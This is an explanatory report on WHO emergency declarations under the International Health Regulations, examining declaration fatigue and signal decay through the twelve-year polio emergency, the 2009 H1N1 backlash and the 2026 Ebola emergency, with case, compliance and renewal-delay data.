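# Declaration fatigue and signal decay in long-running emergencies: the polio emergency, the 2009 H1N1 backlash and AI alerts

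## What is an international health emergency declaration, and in what ways can it lose force?

A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is a formal status that the World Health Organization (WHO) gives to a disease outbreak or other health event that threatens to spread across borders. WHO's Director-General declares it under the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules on how states report health threats and how WHO issues alerts about them. Since those rules took effect in June 2007, Directors-General have declared nine PHEICs. Critics later attacked the first, for H1N1 influenza in 2009, as a false alarm. The second, for polio, began in May 2014 and is still in force.

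WHO declares an international health emergency so that governments will notice and act. It is less clear how well this works after WHO has made many declarations, made one that critics consider wrong, or kept one in place for more than twelve years. The problem is serious for WHO because a declaration compels governments to do very little and works mainly through the attention and trust of the people who hear it. Anyone planning AI alerts that might have to stay active for years faces a similar problem.

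### The definition and the decision

The IHR bind 196 countries, according to WHO's overview, *International Health Regulations*. An amended text has applied to 182 of them since 19 September 2025. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, adopted the amendments in June 2024 in *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024). The IHR define a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) as an extraordinary event that poses a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response.

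The Director-General addressed each of these elements in WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the statement that opened the current Ebola emergency. By 16 May 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo had reported eight laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in its Ituri province. The Director-General called the event extraordinary because of unusual clusters of deaths, the deaths of at least four health workers, eight positive results among the first 13 samples, and the lack of any approved vaccine or treatment for Bundibugyo virus. The risk to other states was already clear because two travellers from the Congo had tested positive in Kampala, Uganda's capital. The Director-General considered the third element met because countries needed to coordinate surveillance and control.

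The IHR set no threshold of cases or deaths for declaring an emergency, and Article 1 does not define "extraordinary". The same article defines a "public health risk" as a likelihood of harm. A Director-General who declares an emergency is therefore judging what could happen, often from limited data; in May 2026 WHO acknowledged "significant uncertainties" about how many people the virus had infected. If the harm does not occur, that does not by itself prove the judgement wrong, so it is hard to settle which declarations were false alarms.

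The process usually starts with a government, which must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible PHEIC. If the Director-General thinks an emergency is under way, the next steps are to consult the affected country and seek the views of an Emergency Committee. The Director-General selects the committee's experts, mostly from a standing roster, and should include at least one nominated by an affected country. The committee advises on whether the event is a PHEIC, when to end one, and what WHO should recommend. The Director-General makes the final decision and must also consider the scientific evidence, the information from affected states, and the risks to health and to international traffic.

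Recent Directors-General have used that freedom. In July 2022 nine members of the committee on mpox (formerly monkeypox) opposed a declaration and six favoured one, but the Director-General declared an emergency anyway. He declared the Ebola emergency on 17 May 2026, two days before the committee first met. The committee's advice informed the recommendations of 22 May, which appear in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026).

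An emergency ends the same way, when the Director-General concludes, after hearing the committee and the affected states, that the event no longer meets the definition. This is a very loose exit criterion (a condition, stated in advance, for ending an alert) because it doesn't specify how few cases, or how long without international spread, would be enough.

### What a declaration does in law

Most of a declaration's legal effects fall on WHO itself. The Director-General must issue recommendations to states. WHO may give all governments information that one government had shared with it in confidence. Since the 2024 amendments, WHO must also work to remove barriers to vaccines, medicines and other products needed for the response. States commit to supporting one another, subject to their own laws and available resources.

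No government has to follow WHO's advice, because every recommendation under the IHR is non-binding. A declaration does not close borders or come with a fixed sum of money. Governments may also go further than WHO advises if they rely on scientific principles and evidence and choose measures no more restrictive than the reasonable alternatives. If their measures turn travellers or goods away, or delay them for more than 24 hours, they have to inform WHO within 48 hours, give their reasons, and review the measures within three months. WHO can then ask them to reconsider but cannot order them to. In its May 2026 statement on Ebola, for example, WHO urged all countries to keep their borders open and not restrict travel or trade, but countries were not required to comply.

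WHO therefore relies mostly on persuasion. A declaration has little effect unless ministries, donors, airlines and the public notice it and believe it, so a loss of attention or credibility weakens WHO more than it would weaken a body that could enforce its decisions.

### Time limits and levels

A PHEIC comes with advice called temporary recommendations. They lapse automatically after three months, but the Director-General may extend them for up to three months at a time. The 2026 Ebola recommendations have followed that cycle. The committee met in May, August and November, and WHO (2026) published the latest version on 27 November.

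The three-month limit applies only to the recommendations. The emergency itself has no expiry date, so it continues even if they lapse. Article 15 also bars temporary recommendations from continuing beyond the second World Health Assembly after the declaration. Polio became a PHEIC on 5 May 2014, and that Assembly met in May 2015. Yet the Director-General extended the polio recommendations again after the committee's 45th meeting, in May 2026, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status* page. On a plain reading of Article 15, the recommendations passed this limit more than eleven years ago. Each review could be treated as a new declaration that restarts the count, but Article 15 has no wording to that effect.

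WHO can also issue standing recommendations, which are non-binding advice for routine or periodic use against a specific, continuing health risk. They do not require an emergency to be in force. The Director-General consults a different panel about them, the Review Committee, and submits them to the next World Health Assembly. WHO has used them for mpox, and they stayed in place after the second mpox emergency ended in September 2025. They come close to a standing status, a label for a danger that persists rather than an alert that the danger has changed.

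Until September 2025 the PHEIC was the only level of alert in the IHR. The amended text has a second one above it, the pandemic emergency. To qualify, an event must already be a PHEIC and must come from a communicable disease. It must also meet four further conditions:

- wide geographical spread to and within several states, or a high risk of it
- demand beyond the capacity of health systems in those states, or a high risk of it
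- substantial social or economic disruption, or a high risk of it
- a need for rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and society

The Director-General decides on both levels through the same procedure, and their legal consequences under the IHR are largely the same. Member states rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" for events that fall short of a PHEIC. WHO has not yet used the higher level. The Director-General found in May 2026 that the Ebola epidemic did not qualify, and he reached the same conclusion after the August meeting, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026). Evidence from other warning systems bears on whether an added level helps an alert keep its force.

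### The nine declarations

Wild polio is not a PHEIC by definition, though it is often treated as one. The confusion comes from Annex 2 of the IHR, which governments use to decide what they must report to WHO. It requires them to report even a single case of four diseases: smallpox, polio from wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). For other events, a government must notify WHO if the answer to at least two of four questions is yes: whether the public health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions.

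Notification only informs WHO of a case, and declaring an emergency is a separate decision. Wild poliovirus paralysed children every year from 2007 to 2014, and the duty to notify was in force throughout, but WHO declared no polio emergency until May 2014. The emergency also covers more than the virus on the list. In WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), the committee reviewed data on wild poliovirus type 1 (WPV1) and on circulating polioviruses descended from the weakened virus in oral vaccine (cVDPV).

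The table gives the dates on which the Director-General declared and ended each PHEIC, taken from WHO's own statements. Some secondary accounts are off by a day, placing the H1N1 declaration on 26 April 2009 or the latest Ebola declaration on 16 May 2026. Lengths are in completed months, and those of the two open emergencies are counted to 5 December 2026.

| Emergency | Declared | Ended | Length |
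|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 | 1 year 3 months (472 days) |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | In force | 12 years 7 months (4,597 days) |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 | 1 year 7 months (599 days) |
| Zika and associated neurological disorders | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 | 9 months (291 days) |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 | 11 months (345 days) |
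| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 | 3 years 3 months (1,191 days) |
| Mpox, first emergency | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | 9 months (292 days) |
| Mpox, second emergency | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | 1 year (387 days) |
| Ebola, Bundibugyo virus | 17 May 2026 | In force | 6 months (202 days) |

The latest Ebola emergency shows no sign of ending soon. On 18 November 2026 the Director-General, agreeing with the committee, determined that the epidemic was still a PHEIC. By 17 November, the Democratic Republic of the Congo alone had reported 11,613 confirmed cases, 5,678 of them fatal, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

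The polio emergency has lasted longer than the seven closed emergencies combined, which total 3,577 days. Because of it, at least one PHEIC has been in force every day since 5 May 2014. Polio was the only one on 1,781 of those days, nearly two in five. WHO had three emergencies open at once in early 2016, in the first half of 2020, and from July 2022 to May 2023. Since May 2014, no one could have told whether a new outbreak was under way just from knowing that WHO had an international health emergency in force.

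### How a declaration can lose force

An emergency declaration can lose force in two ways that are easy to confuse. In declaration fatigue, recipients pay less attention or respond less as an authority repeats or prolongs its emergency declarations. In signal decay, recipients can learn less about the present risk from a declaration.

Declaration fatigue and signal decay can each happen without the other. A health official who reads every polio statement closely still learns little about this month's risk from the fact that the emergency continues, because it also continued in every earlier month. Conversely, people may stop reading warnings even if each one was accurate and specific. Fatigue shows up in what people do, while an analyst can estimate signal decay by comparing the dates of an alert with the course of the risk.

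These losses might have three causes, which call for different remedies. One is that people judge an alarm false, as critics did with H1N1, which gives them a reason to discount the next alarm from the same source, even when it concerns a different disease. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. It depends on perception as much as on the facts, because people may call a declaration false when the risk was real but the worst did not happen. If this is the main cause, WHO would gain from making fewer mistakes and explaining better what a declaration means.

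People could pay less attention to repeated emergency declarations even if every one was justified. WHO has declared three Ebola emergencies since 2014 and two for mpox, with the second mpox emergency starting fifteen months after the first ended. Psychologists call a weakening response to a repeated stimulus habituation. More accurate declarations would not reduce it, but fewer or more varied ones might.

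Leaving an emergency declaration in force for years, as has happened with polio, may do harm. The harm may be limited to polio, where the emergency status can no longer signal a change in the danger. It may also weaken other declarations, if governments conclude from polio that they can live with a PHEIC for years. The obvious remedy is to end the declaration or turn it into a standing status, but either step could suggest that the danger has passed.

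WHO's own history cannot separate these causes cleanly. The polio declaration has stayed in force, but WHO also keeps renewing it. The committee held its 46th meeting on 30 September 2026, according to TravelHealthPro's *Polio*, a notice from a British travel-health service. Nine declarations, made by two Directors-General for very different diseases, are too few for a statistical test. Experiments and field studies on other kinds of warning can vary the number of alarms and the share of false ones independently. However, their subjects are usually individuals facing a local hazard, while WHO's main audience is governments.

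## Why has polio been a declared emergency since 2014?

WHO declared the polio emergency because wild poliovirus had begun to cross borders again after a lull, when the campaign to eradicate the disease seemed close to success. The Director-General has extended it ever since, saying that international spread continues, although most cases now come from a type of virus that the 2014 declaration did not cover. WHO appears never to have published a condition for ending the emergency.

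### The declaration of 5 May 2014

The world had about 350,000 polio cases in 1988 and just over 400 in 2013, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *To Protect Progress, WHO Declares Polio Spread Public Health Emergency* (2014). The Initiative, the partnership that runs the eradication campaign, planned to end the disease by 2018.

Wild poliovirus almost stopped spreading between countries from January 2012 until early 2013, but then it started again. After the first Emergency Committee meeting, WHO (2014) reported that international spread accounted for 60% of polio cases by the end of 2013. There was also growing evidence that adult travellers helped to carry the virus.

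Poliovirus usually spreads least from January to April. But in those months of 2014 it spread from Pakistan to Afghanistan, from Syria to Iraq and from Cameroon to Equatorial Guinea. The committee met by teleconference on 28 and 29 April, just before the season when the virus spreads most. It was most worried about polio-free countries in conflict, where routine vaccination was weak and health services would struggle to contain an imported virus.

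The committee decided unanimously that the spread met the conditions for a PHEIC. It called the spread an "extraordinary event", citing the contrast with the lull, and warned that eradication could fail if the spread continued unchecked. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, agreed, and on 5 May she declared an emergency over "the international spread of wild poliovirus in 2014".

Her recommendations divided ten infected states into two groups. Pakistan, Cameroon and Syria were exporting the virus. They were to ensure that all residents, and visitors staying more than four weeks, had a dose of polio vaccine between four weeks and twelve months before travelling abroad. People leaving at short notice should get a dose by departure, and every vaccinated traveller should carry an international certificate. The other seven states (Afghanistan, Equatorial Guinea, Ethiopia, Iraq, Israel, Nigeria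 and Somalia) only had to encourage travellers to get vaccinated. WHO asked the head of state or government in all ten to declare polio a national public health emergency.

The declaration can be read as mainly political advocacy, a way for WHO to press national leaders and keep donors interested during the last and hardest stage of eradication. Much of the record fits this reading. The request for a national declaration came first in the advice to both groups, and the Global Polio Eradication Initiative described the recommendations as a signal of the international community's commitment. Later committees went further. In WHO's *Statement of the Twenty-first IHR Emergency Committee* (2019), the committee wanted the Director-General to take up polio with heads of state, and in the *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2025), it urged donors to help close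 a funding gap of nearly 30%.

But advocacy does not explain all the measures. Vaccinating travellers is a direct response to evidence that they spread the virus, and a publicity exercise would not have needed certificates or stricter rules for countries exporting the virus. Advocacy and limiting the spread are compatible aims, so it is hard to tell which mattered more to Chan.

### How the emergency grew

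The 2014 declaration covered only wild poliovirus. At its seventh and eighth meetings, the committee also reviewed data on circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus (cVDPV), according to WHO's *Statement on the 8th IHR Emergency Committee meeting* (2016). Where few children are immune, the weakened virus in oral vaccine can pass from person to person and regain the ability to paralyse. The committee saw cVDPV outbreaks as a sign of serious gaps in immunity in countries otherwise free of polio. It also wanted countries to stop outbreaks of type 2, one of the three types of poliovirus, before all countries withdrew the type 2 component of the oral vaccine in 2016.

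The problem grew after the withdrawal. Immunity to type 2 fell as more children were born who had never received that component. Health workers fought outbreaks with a type 2 oral vaccine that could itself seed new ones. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Chan's successor, called this a "vicious cycle" in WHO's *Statement of the twenty-fifth polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2020). WHO listed five countries with type 2 cVDPV in May 2019 and 21 in June 2020. By February 2022 there were 29, although 12 had detected no virus for at least six months, according to WHO's *Statement of the thirty-first Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2022).

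A newer type 2 vaccine is much less likely to revert to a dangerous form, but it has not ended the outbreaks. By the end of 2025, health workers had given more than two billion doses, and WHO had linked 42 new cVDPV strains to the vaccine. Countries reported 463 cVDPV cases in 2024 and 202 in 2025, several times the number of wild cases in each year. Vaccine-derived viruses, which Chan's declaration did not mention, therefore now cause most polio paralysis.

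The country lists grew too. By 2018 WHO had replaced the two original groups with three: states with WPV1 or with type 1 or type 3 cVDPV, states with type 2 cVDPV, and states that were no longer infected but remained vulnerable. The advice for the first group also became stricter, and by 2019 all states in it, whether or not they had exported virus, were supposed to ensure that travellers were vaccinated and to stop residents from leaving without proof of vaccination.

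In October 2025 WHO listed nine countries in the first group, 28 countries and territories in the second and 15 countries in the third. Some appeared twice, so the lists covered 45 places, compared with ten in 2014. The 45 included Finland, Germany, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom.

### The reasons for keeping it going

By late 2018 the original reason for the declaration had weakened. For four years nobody had detected wild virus spreading beyond Afghanistan and Pakistan, which the committee treats as a single area of transmission. In WHO's *Statement of the Nineteenth International Health Regulations (IHR) Emergency Committee* (2018), the committee accepted that the risk of international spread appeared to have fallen substantially since 2014. It said nobody had originally envisaged such a long emergency and called the extension "an exceptional use of the IHR". It also acknowledged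 a "legitimate debate" about whether keeping the declaration might weaken it as a tool for other emergencies.

The committee still voted unanimously to continue the emergency. Poliovirus had recently started crossing the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan again after ten months without cross-border spread, and cVDPV was spreading elsewhere. The members argued that an eradication programme was a special case, and worried that ending the emergency might send "the wrong message" and put earlier gains at risk.

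In 2019 Iran found wild virus in sewage near its border with Pakistan. Genetic tests linked it to virus from Karachi, making it the first detected export from either Afghanistan or Pakistan since 2014. There was no evidence that it had spread within Iran, but the committee rated the risk of international spread as the highest since the emergency began.

The committee made the same assessment in June 2020. Countries had reported 70 wild cases by mid-June, up from 57 in the same period of 2019, and the number of Afghan provinces with wild virus had risen from three to eleven. COVID-19 had forced countries to postpone vaccination campaigns and disrupted surveillance, so the committee was also less sure how much virus was circulating. It acknowledged concerns about the emergency's "lengthy duration" but concluded that the situation was "extraordinary". Of all the extensions, this one comes closest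 to a fresh emergency, because wild virus was spreading and type 2 cVDPV, which had rarely crossed borders in the past, now did so often.

By early 2022, Pakistan had reported no wild case for more than a year, and Afghanistan had reported only four in 2021. But in November 2021, a three-year-old in Malawi's capital, Lilongwe, had developed paralysis from a virus whose closest known relative had been found in Pakistan in 2019. This was the first polio case since 2014 caused by new spread from Afghanistan and Pakistan. WHO did not know when or how the virus had reached Africa, and the committee cited the case as proof that significant risks remained.

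Mozambique then reported wild cases as well. In January 2023, according to WHO's *Statement of the thirty-fourth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2023), the committee thought wild transmission in Afghanistan and Pakistan was very low and expected the next six months to be a "critical opportunity" to stop it. It also raised the possibility of replacing the emergency with standing recommendations, on the advice of an IHR Review Committee. In May, according to WHO's *Statement of the thirty-fifth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2023), the members discussed that option again but felt it was too early to end the emergency. They repeated the concern about sending the wrong message and, in almost the same words, the forecast of a critical six months.

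Wild virus came back strongly in 2024. By October 2025 the committee was again describing intense transmission in southern Afghanistan and parts of Pakistan, and it no longer mentioned the concern about the emergency's length or the idea of standing recommendations in its statement. That month, Germany found wild virus in Hamburg's wastewater that was closely related to virus detected in Kandahar, Afghanistan, in August. In January 2026 the committee cited this finding as an example of international spread when it supported another extension.

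The emergency has remained in force through the committee's two later meetings, in May and September 2026.

### What the case numbers show

WPV1 cases fell from 359 in 2014 to a few dozen a year, then jumped to 176 in 2019, according to WHO's *Statement of the Twenty-Sixth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2020). Cases have since fallen and risen again.

| Year | WPV1 cases worldwide |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 359 |
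| 2015 | 74 |
| 2016 | 37 |
| 2017 | 22 |
| 2018 | 33 |
| 2019 | 176 |
| 2020 | 140 |
| 2021 | 6 |
| 2022 | 30 |
| 2023 | 12 |
| 2024 | 99 |
| 2025 | 52 |
| 2026, up to the 46th meeting | 29 |

The emergency continued in 2021, when cases reached a low point 98% below their 2014 level. It also continued when cases rose more than fivefold in 2019 and eightfold in 2024. The committee took rising cases as evidence that the danger was growing, but when cases fell, it held that the programme could still lose all its gains.

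Recent totals can change after the year ends. In January 2026 WHO had counted 40 wild cases for 2025 but warned that the figure might change, because border closures had stopped Afghanistan from sending samples to the laboratory in Pakistan since October. The total is now 52. The 29 cases reported this year up to the 46th meeting are close to the 28 counted by mid-September 2025, so the case numbers alone show little sign of progress.

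Laboratories testing sewage found WPV1 in 741 samples in 2024 and 747 in 2025, so the number of positive samples stayed level while cases fell by almost half. The count for 2026 so far is 204. Sewage testing can detect infections that doctors would miss, because most people who catch poliovirus never become paralysed. But the counts also depend on how much testing health authorities do. When Afghanistan's positive samples rose from one in 2021 to 22 in 2022, WHO attributed part of the increase to more sampling sites and more frequent tests.

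### Why eradication makes the emergency hard to end

Most health programmes tolerate some disease, so a government can end an emergency over measles or cholera when cases return to their usual level. An eradication programme aims for zero cases everywhere, permanently, so a return to the usual level is not enough.

Any remaining transmission can undo the gains, sometimes far away. In the Malawi case, the virus had apparently travelled from Pakistan to southern Africa. Its closest known genetic match was about two years old, so it may have circulated undetected for a long time. Low case numbers in Pakistan were real progress, but they could not rule out hidden transmission elsewhere.

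The stakes also rise as cases fall. If WHO ends the emergency too early and the virus spreads again, it could lose decades of work. If it waits another three months, the direct cost is small: a meeting, a statement and more of the same advice to countries. Weighing only these two costs, a committee would extend the emergency even if it thought a resurgence was unlikely, and the closer the programme came to success, the less risk it would accept. In the end the tolerated risk approaches zero. (A long emergency may have other costs, such as a general loss of credibility, but those are harder to see at any single meeting.)

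The committee made a similar argument in 2018, saying that in an eradication programme the "mere existence of the virus in a country" requires strenuous emergency measures, whatever the number of cases. This is a good reason to keep vaccinating and testing intensively, but a weaker reason to keep a PHEIC, because countries could do both under standing recommendations. The committee feared losing the message that the emergency label sends.

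### Was there ever an exit criterion?

WHO has published conditions for taking a country off its lists. In 2014 an exporting state could stop the travel measures after six months without a new export if it could document high-quality eradication work in all infected and high-risk areas. Without that documentation, it had to wait at least twelve months. The other infected states had the same time limits, counted from when they last detected wild virus.

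The current waiting periods are longer. A country counts as infected for at least 13 months after its last case or positive sample, which allows 12 months without the virus and one more for testing and reporting. WHO can demand more of countries where polio is endemic or outbreaks have lasted for years. Once a country no longer counts as infected, it spends 12 months on a watch list, so it remains subject to WHO's recommendations for at least 25 months after the last detection.

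None of these conditions applies to the emergency as a whole. In its statements, WHO does not specify how few cases or infected countries, or how long a period without international spread, would end the PHEIC. The committee accepted in 2018 that the risk had fallen substantially and said in 2023 that it was "too early" to stop, but it did not name a level of risk low enough to end the emergency either time. Governments and outside experts therefore cannot check how close the emergency is to ending.

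In practice, the emergency may end only with eradication, when there would be no countries left to list. Its end would then depend on targets that the programme keeps missing. When Chan declared the emergency, the plan was to end polio by 2018. By January 2023, the aim was to eradicate wild virus and stop type 2 cVDPV outbreaks by the end of that year. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gives targets of 2026 for interrupting wild virus and 2028 for stopping the type 2 outbreaks. If the last type 2 detection came at the very end of 2028, the country rules would keep countries on the lists until early 2031, more than 16 years after the emergency was declared.

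The Director-General could end it sooner, because the IHR do not require eradication.

### Is polio still an "extraordinary event"?

Polio easily meets two parts of the definition of a PHEIC. The virus still poses a risk to other states through international spread, as its detection in Hamburg's wastewater showed, and countries still need to coordinate their response. Afghanistan and Pakistan, for example, keep reinfecting each other and try to vaccinate on both sides of the border at the same time.

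The dispute is about the word "extraordinary". Critics can argue that an event lasting more than twelve years has become ordinary, however serious it is. The design of the IHR supports this argument. Temporary recommendations have a three-month limit and there is a separate provision for standing ones, which suggests that the drafters expected a PHEIC to be short. Critics can also cite the committee itself, which in its 2018 statement described the long extension as outside what anyone had planned.

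The committee says the emergency has continued because international spread has not stopped and has sometimes taken new forms. This is partly convincing. The committee had a clear basis for calling the situation extraordinary in 2014 and 2020, because spread had worsened compared with the recent past. In 2014, spread had nearly ceased and then resumed in the low season. In 2020, type 2 cVDPV was crossing borders far more often than before.

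The argument is weaker in years when the committee mainly reports that the spread is continuing. Many diseases cross borders all the time without becoming PHEICs. A change that was new in 2020 is also harder to call extraordinary five years later. The number of places with type 2 cVDPV was 28 in both January 2023 and October 2025. The word "extraordinary" does not appear in the reasons listed for the extensions of January 2023, May 2023 and October 2025. Those reasons describe "ongoing" risks, most of which had appeared in earlier statements.

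There are still two ways to defend the status. One is to treat the emergency as a series of events under a single name. Chan declared an emergency over the spread of wild virus "in 2014", while recent decisions by Directors-General refer to the "poliovirus situation", which covers both wild and vaccine-derived virus. Of the ten states on the first list, only Afghanistan and Pakistan still have endemic wild virus. On this reading, no single event has lasted twelve years. But WHO should then show each time that the latest event is extraordinary, and it has not done so consistently.

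The other defence is that trying to eradicate a human disease is extraordinary, so anything that threatens the attempt qualifies as an emergency. The committee came close to saying this in 2018. But the IHR define an emergency by the risk to public health, and failing to meet a goal is not the same as facing a new danger. If a threat to eradication is enough, polio will meet the definition for as long as the programme exists and the virus survives.

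The IHR do not define "extraordinary" and leave the decision to the Director-General, so it is hard to call the extensions unlawful on the ground that polio is no longer extraordinary. The term fits the situation in 2014 and the deterioration in 2019 and 2020 well. For most of the other years, WHO has made a better case that polio still needs an international response than that it is still an extraordinary event.

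## Does the polio declaration still change what anyone does?

The polio declaration still changes some behaviour. Afghanistan and Pakistan vaccinate people at border crossings, and travel-health services elsewhere update their advice when WHO revises its lists of infected countries. There is much less evidence that it still influences heads of government or donors. WHO now takes far longer to renew the declaration than it did in 2023. Nobody seems to have measured public attention to it over time.

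### What would count as evidence of decay

If the declaration has lost force, we would expect journalists to cover it less, governments to follow its advice less closely, officials to handle it more slowly, or donors to give less. Each of these is a flawed measure of the declaration's force.

Press coverage comes closest to measuring attention, but journalists also write less about polio when the virus paralyses fewer children, and a health ministry can act on a WHO statement that no newspaper mentions. Compliance matters more, since WHO declares emergencies to influence governments. But a government may vaccinate travellers for its own reasons, or fail to because it does not control its border.

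Delays within WHO are easy to calculate from published dates. But a staff shortage or a more urgent outbreak may cause them, and they are little help in judging how anyone outside WHO responds. Funding is the least precise measure, because donors pay for the eradication programme rather than the emergency, and may cut polio money as part of wider cuts to health aid.

### Vaccinating travellers

The best figures on compliance come from the early years. *Modeling the costs and benefits of temporary recommendations for poliovirus exporting countries* (Duintjer Tebbens and Thompson, 2017) uses the vaccinations that countries reported for 2014 to 2016. WHO had issued its travel advice to five countries with wild virus. Three gave WHO evidence that they had carried it out on a substantial scale, but Equatorial Guinea and Syria did not.

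| Country | Months under the advice | People vaccinated at borders, ports and airports | People vaccinated at health facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 32 | 1,154,513 | 13,633,910 |
| Afghanistan | 20 | 301,411 | 1,672,721 |
| Cameroon | 11 | 42,507 | 0 |

Pakistan's total of nearly 14.8 million vaccinations shows that the declaration led to a very large effort there. The Afghan figure for health facilities is barely more than a guess, because it is the midpoint between one source that implies no vaccinations and another that implies more than 3.3 million. None of the figures measures the share of travellers who were vaccinated. They also cover compliance only up to the end of 2016, when the emergency was still fairly new.

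Later evidence is thinner. According to WHO, the Emergency Committee noted in October 2025 that vaccination at border crossings was reducing the risk from people returning to Afghanistan from Pakistan. Three months later, the committee still advised supervising that vaccination more closely and recording how many travellers were found to be unvaccinated after crossing. Border vaccination therefore continues, but WHO does not seem to know how many travellers the vaccinators miss.

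It is harder to tell whether the advice has kept the virus from spreading. From 2014 to 2016, no known outbreak in a polio-free country came from the countries that had followed it. Duintjer Tebbens and Thompson estimated how many outbreaks there would have been without the advice. They took the rate from 2004 to 2013, about one imported outbreak for every 140 reported wild cases, and applied it to the cases in Pakistan, Afghanistan and Cameroon. They picked each simulated outbreak at random from 58 real ones and ran the model 1,000 times.

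On average, the simulated outbreaks cost $240 million, compared with $24 million for vaccinating travellers. The benefits exceeded the costs in 77% of the runs.

This is weak evidence that the advice worked, because the model counts the whole difference between the simulated outbreaks and the real total of zero as an effect of the advice. Polio-free countries might have avoided outbreaks anyway if they had improved their own vaccination. The old rate may also be too high for Pakistan and Afghanistan, since more of the earlier exports had come from Nigeria and India. Even at the old rate, 7.5% of the runs produced no outbreaks. Duintjer Tebbens and Thompson accept that nobody can know what would have happened without the advice.

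The advice has not stopped exports altogether. Since 2019, wild virus linked to Pakistan or Afghanistan has turned up in Iran, Malawi and Germany.

Jooma (2014) predicted this kind of failure soon after the declaration in *Polio Travel Restrictions*, published in a Pakistani medical journal. He argued that the people who had carried the virus from Pakistan to China, Iraq and Syria had mostly travelled by land, so vaccinating every air passenger was "unnecessarily punitive" and probably ineffective. WHO's current advice covers road, air and sea travel, which partly answers his objection, but a busy land border is much harder to control than an airport.

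Screening for sick travellers would not work either. *COVID-19 in comparison with other emerging viral diseases* describes a model that estimated 665 exported infections in 2014, more than 99% of them without symptoms. Pakistan accounted for 78% of the total, which helps explain why the travel advice has affected it most.

### What other countries do

Travel-health services still use WHO's lists. After the October 2025 meeting, TravelHealthPro told British readers that 14 countries and territories had changed status, which could affect which vaccines travellers needed. The United States responded to the original declaration with *Interim CDC Guidance for Polio Vaccination for Travel to and from Countries*, which warned travellers that affected countries might require proof of vaccination before letting them leave.

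Not all of these practices depend on an emergency. India began requiring proof of polio vaccination from Pakistani travellers around the time it was declared polio-free, shortly before WHO declared the emergency.

Governments seem to follow the advice selectively. In March 2026 WHO put Germany in the same group as Afghanistan and Pakistan because of the wild virus in Hamburg's wastewater. Under WHO's advice for that group, Germany should have declared a national public health emergency and stopped residents from leaving without proof of polio vaccination. There is no sign that it did either. This may have been sensible, since later samples from Hamburg were negative, but it suggests that a rich country can ignore the strictest advice without obvious consequences.

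The request for national emergency declarations has fared badly more generally. In January 2026 the committee said that countries had not followed it "consistently".

### Pressure on leaders and donors

Shakeel, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving the end game*, argue that WHO declared the emergency primarily to stimulate political advocacy. On those terms the first years look like a success, as Pakistan's wild cases fell by 97% between 2014 and 2017. They think the decline probably reflects more vaccination, including a campaign that reached 38.8 million children in November 2017. They do not estimate how much of that effort Pakistan would have made without the declaration. Cases rose again in 2019 while the declaration was still in force.

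The committee praised the direct involvement of Pakistan's prime minister in January 2026. But Afghanistan has had no house-to-house vaccination campaigns since October 2024, and northern Yemen has still not responded properly to its type 2 outbreak, although more than 4.5 million young children there lack protection. In both places the authorities or the security situation keep vaccinators out, and the emergency declaration has not changed that.

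The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Closing the final gaps* reports that Razia Pendse, chief of staff to the Director-General, described the remaining gaps in vaccination, access and money as "gaps in political will" at the 2026 World Health Assembly. Her diagnosis is a problem for anyone who values the declaration mainly as political pressure, because WHO had by then applied that pressure for twelve years.

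The funding evidence is mixed. The eradication programme's board approved a reduced budget of $786 million for 2026, according to the Initiative's *Meeting of the Polio Oversight Board (POB)* (2025). Three months later, donors pledged $1.9 billion at a meeting in Abu Dhabi, according to Rotary Belux's *Polio vaccination campaign*. In January 2026 the committee still put the shortfall at nearly 30%, the same as before the pledges. Donors have not abandoned polio, but neither the cut nor the pledges can be traced to the emergency status, because other health programmes were losing money at the same time.

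### How long WHO takes to renew the emergency

WHO's own handling of the emergency has become much slower. In 2020 the committee reported on its October meeting after eight days, according to *Public health round-up* (2020), a news column in WHO's journal. WHO's *Statement of the Thirtieth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2021) and *Statement of the Thirty-third Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2022) each came out 20 days after the meeting. WHO was quicker in 2023, when the slowest report, *Statement following the Thirty-seventh Meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee for Polio* (2023), took ten days. The long delays began with the *Statement of the Thirty-ninth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2024).

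| Meeting | Committee met | WHO published its statement | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26th | 14 October 2020 | 22 October 2020 | 8 |
| 30th | 3 November 2021 | 23 November 2021 | 20 |
| 33rd | 12 October 2022 | 1 November 2022 | 20 |
| 34th | 25 January 2023 | 2 February 2023 | 8 |
| 35th | 3 May 2023 | 12 May 2023 | 9 |
| 36th | 16 August 2023 | 25 August 2023 | 9 |
| 37th | 12 December 2023 | 22 December 2023 | 10 |
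| 39th | 8 July 2024 | 13 August 2024 | 36 |
| 40th | 6 November 2024 | 3 December 2024 | 27 |
| 42nd | 18 June 2025 | 28 July 2025 | 40 |
| 43rd | 1 October 2025 | 11 November 2025 | 41 |
| 44th | 14 January 2026 | 4 March 2026 | 49 |
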